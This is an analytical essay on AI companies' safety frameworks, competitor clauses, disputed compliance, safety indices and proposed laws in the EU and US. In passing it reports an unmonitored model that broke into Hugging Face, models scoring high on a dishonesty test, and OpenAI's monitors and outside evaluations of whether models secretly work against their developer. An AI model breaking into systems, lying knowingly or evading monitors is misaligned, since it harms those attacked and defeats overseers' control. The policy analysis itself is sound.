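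If OpenAI's critics are right, it released a High model without safeguards it had promised, and no rival's conduct was involved. If OpenAI is right, it wrote a requirement that depended on an ability it couldn't measure. Neither reading is reassuring, because a company that interprets its own rules can relax them without invoking a competitor clause.

Google's dispute began on 12 February 2026, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to evaluate an updated model if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the older model's evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said additional tests had confirmed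 that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

That inference is plausible but unproven. The jump in the score is much harder to dismiss, because it was a material increase in any ordinary sense of the term. Google says it kept its promise to test, and it may well have, but users had no published results for the model they were using.

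Two months later, Google DeepMind loosened the rule in version 3.1. A large increase in performance now requires a full assessment only if the company also believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If Gallagher quotes the earlier condition in full, the February update could comply with the new rule even though it arguably broke the old one. The company's change log mentions only "more detail" on risk management.

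xAI's case is the clearest because its rule contained a number. Gallagher counts xAI's full version of August 2025 as six months past the deadline that the company had set itself for meeting its Seoul commitments. In it, xAI set a limit for releasing a model: a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly say false things. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

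xAI replied that people would use this model for programming and not as a general assistant, so the result did not "pose serious concerns". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit had no exception for a model's intended use. Gallagher adds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, since it can act as well as talk. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just inside the limit.

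Of these disputes, only xAI's involves a clear breach of a numerical rule. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. In the other disputes, the rules were vague enough for the companies to defend what they did.

These disputes do not show that compliance is getting worse. The Midas Project looks for violations and has no reason to count the releases where companies kept their promises, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Companies also have more rules to break than they did in 2023, and their models now trigger requirements that used to be hypothetical, so disputes would increase even if companies had not become less careful.

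### Are the safeguards in use weaker?

Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best early evidence that a company will add protection before it knows a model is dangerous. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but its policy required it to assume so unless it could show otherwise. Instead of continuing to test before release, it accepted extra work and the risk of annoying customers to guard against a danger it could not rule out.

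The decision shows that a framework can change what a company does, since ASL-3 existed only because the policy had described it in advance. The ASL-3 protections have also remained in place. But this was one decision by one company, and Anthropic could easily bear the burden. It is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the required safeguards were years away, as the company expected them to be when it rewrote the policy nine months later.

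OpenAI made its monitoring much stricter in August 2026. It said that month that it had previously concentrated on internal use of its best models and on their largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web reported that the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been monitored at all.

In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators review what the model did, its available reasoning and the rest of the session. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff must then stop the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol,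 and extended it to every use of Astra with tools. It also introduced stronger sandboxes and cut off riskier work from the internet.

These additions are demanding, and they are evidence against the idea that competition has steadily removed safeguards. But OpenAI made them after a break-in, at least partly to close a gap that outsiders hadn't known about. OpenAI is also describing its own system, and the rule about pausing within 30 minutes depends on how well staff respond to alerts.

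More protection also need not mean less risk. Suppose a company blocks 90% of attempts to misuse its old model, and 1% of the remaining attempts lead to serious harm. That is one harmful result per 1,000 attempts:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

It then releases a more capable model and blocks 95% of attempts, but 5% of those that get through now lead to harm:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

The company has halved the share of attempts that get through, but the risk per attempt is still two and a half times as high as before. A comparison of the two sets of safeguards would therefore show an improvement even though the residual risk has risen. Both companies' new protections cover models far more capable than those of 2023, and no outsider has the figures to tell whether the protections or the models' capabilities have grown faster.

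### What do independent scores show?

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored all the companies on governance, another scored them on everything else, and two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve frameworks' provisions for each criterion would score 54%.

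The scores are low partly because the criteria describe practices that older industries took decades to develop. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which may have helped G42 score well. The study assesses what companies write, so a company with strong internal practices and a short document scores badly. The study also found that vague wording often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. This finding is more useful than the ranking, and the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think support it.

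The study provides less evidence about change over time. The researchers kept their criteria fixed so that they could score later versions the same way, and xAI and Google DeepMind lost points on several criteria when they revised their frameworks. But Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2, which still had the pause commitment, and nobody has published a score on the same scale for its replacement.

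The Future of Life Institute has published its index several times, which allows a longer comparison. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and openness, using evidence up to 3 June. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3. The table compares these scores with those in the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025) and the December 2025 edition, for the seven companies that all three covered.

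| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | C | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) |

Every company except xAI improved its overall score over the full year, but since December four companies' scores have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the July edition as evidence of retreat. The reviewers did say that companies had retreated from pause pledges, but the overall scores don't show a general decline.

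Anthropic dropped its most famous commitment between the two July editions, and the reviewers told it to reverse the decision, yet its score rose by 0.02. The index covers so much that a company can make up for a weaker promise by publishing more, testing more or joining more outside reviews. Small changes in score probably mean nothing, because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the number of indicators has risen to 37 from 33 in an earlier edition that Stelling and colleagues describe. DeepSeek's move from F to D and back to F within a year looks more like noise than a brief improvement in safety.

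### Did competition cause the changes?

Competition would lead companies to revise their frameworks, but so would other factors. Companies discover through using their policies that some thresholds don't work. Governments have left most of the content to the companies, so companies are free to delete a promise. And as models improve, requirements that once had no practical effect become immediate obstacles. Any of these factors could explain a revision, so a revision alone is not evidence of competition in particular.

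The reasons companies give are somewhat more informative. The table lists the main changes for which a company's explanation, or the lack of one, is on record.

| Change | Reason the company gave | Did it cite other developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds its footnote, October 2024 | Its own contribution to the risk would be small | Yes |
| Google DeepMind makes its protocols depend on the field, February 2025 | Some safeguards work only if everyone adopts them | Yes |
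| OpenAI adds its competitor clause, April 2025 | A rival's unprotected model would limit what OpenAI's safeguards achieve | Yes |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | It would handle the risk through other policies | No |
| xAI replaces "would" with "may", August 2025 | No clear reason | No |
| Google DeepMind loosens its definitions, September 2025 | It was sharpening them | No |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | A careful company that stopped would let careless ones set the pace | Yes |
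| Google DeepMind raises its security level, April 2026 | Protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals | No |

Companies have cited other developers when they wrote exceptions or gave up pausing, but not when they made quieter edits. Even for the exceptions and abandoned pauses, most of the reasons they gave concern the effect of safeguards on the world. OpenAI did not say that it added the clause because it feared losing customers. Only Anthropic came close to giving such a reason, when its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competitors "blazing ahead" in remarks to TIME. Karnofsky's account supports Kaplan's remarks, since the pause Karnofsky described would have done serious commercial damage mainly because rivals would have kept going.

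A company's own explanation is imperfect evidence. The company may overstate the role of competitors, because blaming them is more flattering than admitting that a promise was badly designed or unwelcome. It may also leave competitors out when the real reason was commercial. Gallagher recalls a prediction that didn't rely on explanations given afterwards. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two critics of such policies, predicted that companies would discard them once they became inconvenient, because the investors and suppliers of computing power behind expensive training runs would not tolerate lost returns. Anthropic's decision fits that prediction well.

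Other changes fit the competition theory badly. Meta gave up a definition that had protected it whenever a rival had an equivalent model, Google DeepMind raised its security standard, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring, although all three were competing as hard in 2026 as in 2025. Part of the explanation is probably that competing companies strengthen promises that are easy to keep and abandon burdensome ones, pausing being the most burdensome of all, but OpenAI's monitoring was burdensome too.

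What companies have learned explains some revisions better than others. Anthropic found that its quick biology tests were no longer conclusive, and it explained its new policy publicly and at length. It is harder to see what lesson led Google DeepMind to remove the figure of twice the earlier rate without replacing it, since a company that learns a threshold is badly placed would normally move it.

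Regulation seems to have both strengthened and weakened companies' commitments. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, and OpenAI's tier for manipulation appeared in a document about legal compliance. But according to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. Just before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels.

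Political pressure may also have influenced the change. Tech Newsday noted that Anthropic's rewrite coincided with a meeting at which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly told Amodei to loosen safeguards on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. This pressure probably explains little of the change, because the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about pausing, and Karnofsky had been working on the new policy for about a year.

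Competition and better models are the hardest causes to separate, because the effect of each depends on the other. While a company's models are far below the threshold, a promise to pause doesn't restrict it, however fierce the competition. Once a model comes close, pausing could lose the company customers, and how many depends on what rivals offer. Anthropic gave up its commitment two weeks after saying that it could barely rule out having crossed a threshold, when both causes would have had the most influence. The case that competition played a large part in that decision is strong. The public evidence of motive for xAI's and Google DeepMind's quieter edits is little more than their timing.

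## Can law or shared standards set a minimum that rivals cannot lower?

A company that writes its own safety rules can rewrite them when a rival becomes less careful. A law could prevent this by fixing a level of protection that every developer must keep, whatever the others do. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, instead make each company publish and follow its own rules. The European Union asks for more, but it still lets companies propose how much risk is acceptable.

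### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control and help with biological weapons. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

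A company that signs the Code must define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and explain why it considers the risk acceptable. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the systemic risks "stemming from the model" acceptable. Each company chooses its own criteria, so the Code does not set one level of safety for the whole industry, but the company must justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

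Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether a company may take its competitors into account when it makes that judgement about safety. The phrase "stemming from the model" could mean all the harm people might do with the model, even if they could have done the same with a rival's. It could also mean only the harm that would not otherwise happen, which would let a company subtract any harm its rivals' models already make possible.

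A general instruction in the Code favours the first reading. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the Code's statement that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important". If every developer could subtract the harm that others made possible, several interchangeable models could all pass without anyone having to reduce the risk, which would defeat the purpose of mitigating it. Until the AI Office or a court settles the point, however, a company can still argue for the second reading.

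The Code also has lighter procedures for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company may skip some of the testing by outside evaluators. The reference model can belong to another developer, but its risks must be acceptable, and the company must know enough about how it works and how it is protected. A rival's careless release would therefore make a poor reference model. The lighter procedures reduce testing and paperwork but don't permit weaker safeguards.

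The Code does let a company take other developers into account on security. A company need not apply the Code's protections against theft to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's rule, which covers models about equal to what is publicly available. But it does not specify which capabilities to compare, and a model might be weaker than an open-weight model in general but stronger in biology.

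### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing their thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards they apply and how they decide whether those safeguards are good enough. The law does not specify where the thresholds should be or how strong the safeguards must be.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't restrict those reasons, so a company could cite a competitor's release of a similar model without the same protections. It could also weaken its rules first and explain the change up to 30 days later.

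A company could also use a competitor clause already in its legally required framework, without changing the framework. California's attorney general could then seek a penalty if the company failed to meet the clause's conditions, such as a promise to stay stricter than its rival.

This is less useful than it sounds for OpenAI, because its competitor clause is in the *Preparedness Framework*, not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how OpenAI complies with California's law. California could more easily enforce that document's promise about residual risk, but OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

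SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI announced without any basis that its reduced safeguards were still stricter than a rival's, it might break this rule no matter where the promise was written down.

California's legislators did reject the rival's model as a baseline in one place, the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form somewhere other than an AI model. A company therefore can't argue that its model's instructions for making a weapon fall outside it just because another chatbot gives the same ones. The definition affects which risks a framework must cover, but not how far the company must reduce them.

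In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that went further than California's law by banning the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a minimum, but a vague one, because a company could have argued that a release that added little to existing danger did not create an unreasonable risk. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, follows California in requiring developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and it treats changes to the framework in much the same way. New York will also have a dedicated office to oversee developers, who must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

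### What a court could decide after an accident

Negligence law may set a minimum that these statutes do not. A company sued after an attack might argue that its safeguards were as good as anyone else's. In the United States, common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not a full defence.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast sailed into a gale, and the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio, so they missed the storm warnings that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that the courts decide what care requires.

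An AI company that had lowered its safeguards to match a rival would be in a worse position than the tug owner, because it would have removed a safeguard it already had. If it had run a classifier for a year, for example, it could hardly argue that the classifier was impractical.

The company could also argue that the attacker could have got the same help from its rival. Asbestos cases offer a partial analogy. Workers had often inhaled fibres from many manufacturers' products over decades and could not show whose fibres had made them ill. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against several manufacturers together. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's Supreme Court required a worker to show only that exposure to a company's product had been a substantial factor in raising his risk of cancer. A manufacturer could not escape liability merely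 because the worker had also inhaled fibres from other companies' products.

The comparison with asbestos fits best when an attacker has used two models for different parts of one plan, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because both developers have then contributed to the harm. It fits less well when the attacker used only one model, because the other added nothing, whereas each exposure to asbestos adds to a worker's dose. Even then, the developer of the model the attacker used would have trouble blaming its rival.

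A bigger difference is that asbestos injured people who used it normally, while an AI model would usually cause a catastrophe through somebody's crime. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a criminal's choices unless the company could have foreseen them. AI companies have made foreseeability easier to prove by publishing frameworks that describe the crimes they fear.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company with $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A lawsuit over a smaller accident is therefore more likely to keep safeguards strong than the threat of a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

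### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that the companies would "self-police".

An auditor could check whether a company follows its own controls. That would have helped in the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think, where outsiders had to argue from published wording. But the Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and checking each company against its own controls does not hold them all to the same minimum. A company whose controls allow it to lower its safeguards because of a rival could do so and still pass its audit.

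According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that even one company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His argument is a reason for legislation, and part of the evidence for it is that Anthropic had withdrawn its own pause commitment nine months earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

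Competitor clauses most lack a trustworthy account of a developer's hidden safeguards, which outside evaluators working within the company could supply. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators and give them access similar to its employees', and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. The terms below come from thezvi's account, which quotes OpenAI and several of the evaluators.

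| Evaluator | What it will examine | Length | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, still needs agreement |
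| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Under its terms, Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is better than silence, but readers would not learn what the employee had said.

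These terms give the evaluators much less access than an employee has. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the Accord, and thezvi thinks that claim is plausible because Altman had promised more than the Accord required. He welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose good partners.

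None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own framework or compare OpenAI's safeguards with a rival's. METR is already well placed to make that comparison because it has also reviewed private material from Anthropic, and it may soon know more about both companies' models than either knows about the other's. Confidentiality agreements would presumably stop it from passing on details, but the companies could let it disclose only whether a given safeguard at one is at least as effective as its counterpart at the other.

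### Can rivals agree on a minimum themselves?

If the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind turned their support for slower development into an agreement, they would face a problem under US antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and three leading competitors jointly delaying their products would look a lot like a cartel restricting supply.

AI developers that agree to a pause might violate antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors justify a restraint by arguing that competition is itself dangerous. The case for an agreed pause in AI is similar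 to the engineers' argument.

Other cooperation carries less legal risk. Companies can usually share information about threats, publish their test methods or help write technical standards, and the Frontier Model Forum exists partly for such work. A standard for the safeguards a dangerous model needs would carry a risk in between. Courts would probably weigh its benefits against its effect on competition, and would be more suspicious if the largest companies had written it so that smaller ones couldn't comply.

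Antitrust law also affects how a company could gather evidence for a competitor clause. The company would need to know a rival's current safeguards and perhaps its plans, but competitors that exchange such sensitive information directly risk violating antitrust law. An outside body that reviewed the information and reported only its conclusion would reduce that risk.

A company can still decide on its own to slow down, and Congress could authorise an agreement or impose the rule itself. Legislation could therefore bind companies that would rather not join and protect the ones that do.

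### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

In September 2026, OpenAI called for national and international standards, with common measurements and ways of reporting incidents, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It set out an idea for common standards on 30 November, in the essay by Altman and Greg Brockman.

The November proposal would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities and require a demonstration of adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability level. Infocom reports that the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people's abilities develop. Neither reason depends on how careless a rival is, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause does.

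Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. They would focus the first level on whether developers can still monitor their models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

OpenAI would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, which falls to 2 if the model improves to one in two. Perplexity is attractive because it changes smoothly as models improve and a company can compute it early in training.

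OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. A small example shows one reason. Suppose two models each give the same passage a total probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. One company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 50:

First model: 2^(100/100) = 2

Second model: 2^(100/50) = 4

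The second model looks much worse, although only the counting differs. A standard could correct for this by measuring per character and specifying which text to use, but companies would then have to keep that text out of their training data. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements from letting a model reason step by step before it answers, as Pachocki accepts. A model could become more dangerous that way without crossing the limit.

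As a first step toward a common measure, OpenAI published figures tracking its own models over time. The figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Unless this is settled, a company that refused to join could keep releasing poorly protected models, and its rivals would have the same reason as before to lower their safeguards.

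### Amodei's proposal for legislation

Amodei's plan, published a few hours earlier the same day, relies on a regulator from the start. He describes it as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five elements.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes rules that would require companies to assess risks before releasing a new frontier model, and each time they start to train one or use one internally. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. They would also stage attacks on the company's defences around its weights and algorithmic secrets. Embedded evaluators, modelled on bank supervisors, would become compulsory at every frontier company.

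A legal waiting period would keep a significantly more capable new model from helping to build its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend, probably with some exceptions for safety work. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. Constantin reports that the company began it within weeks of saying that its models met its own threshold for dramatically speeding up research.

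The fifth element matters most for competitor clauses. An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and could block the training or use of a model that crossed a threshold without meeting them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes that this approach would not be limited to models that pose an imminent risk, and that Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. A company that failed to meet the requirements could not use a rival's conduct as an excuse. A competitor clause could still apply to promises that went beyond the legal minimum.

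InfoCom reports that Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules, and wants states to be free to adopt stricter ones. Both policies would help keep a legal minimum from becoming the most that anyone does.

### Who would benefit from such rules?

Critics replied that the leading companies would be writing rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that established companies with large legal teams could shut new competitors out of the market, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also objected that Amodei said much about controlling AI but didn't address how to control the officials who could shut it down.

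The worry about costs is reasonable. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers, as California does for the most burdensome requirements in SB 53. Amodei says the regulation Anthropic supports applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies.

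A critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this. He claims that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, whereas the threshold in California and New York is 10²⁶ and today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. If he is right, the rules would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used for frontier models. That would support the charge of self-interest far better than speculation about motives does, but legislators could fix the problem by raising the threshold.

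Anthropic would also have to obey the rules, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is at least four times as long as the one it chose for itself. But a company can gain from a restriction that hurts its rivals more than itself, and the best protection against this is to have someone other than the leading companies set the requirements.

The plan would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air points out that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are public, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. This is a serious problem because the argument for lowering safeguards is strongest when an equally capable open-weight model is available. A minimum for US companies would stop them from acting on that argument but would not weaken it. Amodei proposes tighter export controls on chips and equipment, so that US companies keep enough of a lead to be careful. The EU's rules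 apply to foreign developers who offer models in Europe, but no regulator can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the standard that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate". On that view, a law that copied the most careful company's current practice would set the minimum too low.

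### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had several competing drafts but had passed none. The drafts differ on whether the government could stop a release and whether states could keep stricter rules.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft in June that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in November Trahan called instead for a federal law that would leave more protective state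 laws in force. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill is being rewritten along those lines.

The difference matters if the federal minimum turns out to be low, because under the earlier wording states could not have raised it for companies in those areas. At a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that companies need one standard across all 50 states. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, makes a similar case in response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell.

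Senate negotiators had a stronger draft in September. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Compulsory testing achieves less if the government cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release but could not stop the release. Developers could also release a model if the Center missed a deadline. If the Center could finish four evaluations in a quarter and companies had ten models ready, they could release six untested and still comply.

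Even if officials had the power to block a release, they would still need a baseline for judging the model's risk. If they asked whether the model would make the country meaningfully less safe than it already was, the competitor's model would count as part of the baseline, and Congress would have written a competitor clause into law. California's definition avoids this by excluding other AI models from the comparison.

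### How could a competitor clause be redrafted?

A company need not wait for Congress to improve its own clause. OpenAI's could be rewritten along these lines, with the numbers only as examples:

> We may reduce a required safeguard because of another developer's model only if:
>
> 1. our remaining safeguards still block at least 90% of misuse attempts in a test run by an independent body, whatever other developers do;
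> 2. that body confirms that the other model is at least as capable in the same area, is less protected, and is available to the same attackers;
> 3. we have given the regulator 30 days' notice and it has not objected;
> 4. the reduction ends after 90 days, or earlier if the other developer improves its protection, unless we repeat all these steps.
>
> We will not use this clause for risks from loss of control.

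The first condition sets a fixed minimum instead of one that moves with the rival's safeguards. It also limits how far a company can weaken its own safeguards through repeated small steps. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of attempts and, at each renewal, increases the share it lets through by a fifth. That share rises from 5% to 6%, 7.2% and then 8.64%. A fourth increase would bring it to 10.37%, which the clause would forbid even if the rival had abandoned its safeguards altogether. The company would have to set a stricter figure for a Critical model than for a High one, since each successful attempt could do more damage.

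Requiring outside confirmation would make the clause hard to invoke in response to a rival's closed model, because the rival would have to give the evaluators access. A company could invoke it mostly in response to open-weight models, which is a sensible restriction because the reasoning behind the clause is strongest there.

The notice should be confidential at first, so that it does not direct attackers to the rival's model. A regulator could warn the rival and give it time to repair its safeguards, which might remove the reason for the reduction. The company would publish its decision when the reduction took effect. A regulator that received notices from every company could also add up the reductions, which no single developer can do. In Europe, the AI Office could receive the notices. The United States has no federal body with the duty to receive them.

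The expiry date requires the company to gather its evidence again and restores the safeguard by default. It has less effect when the rival's model is open-weight, because the facts will look much the same after 90 days. The company should still have to check whether attackers are using that model.

OpenAI could avoid all of these conditions by amending its framework. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment this way, without using its footnote. The redrafted clause would need to cover amendments too, and require the same 30 days' notice before a weaker version takes effect. California's 30-day period starts only after the company has made the change.
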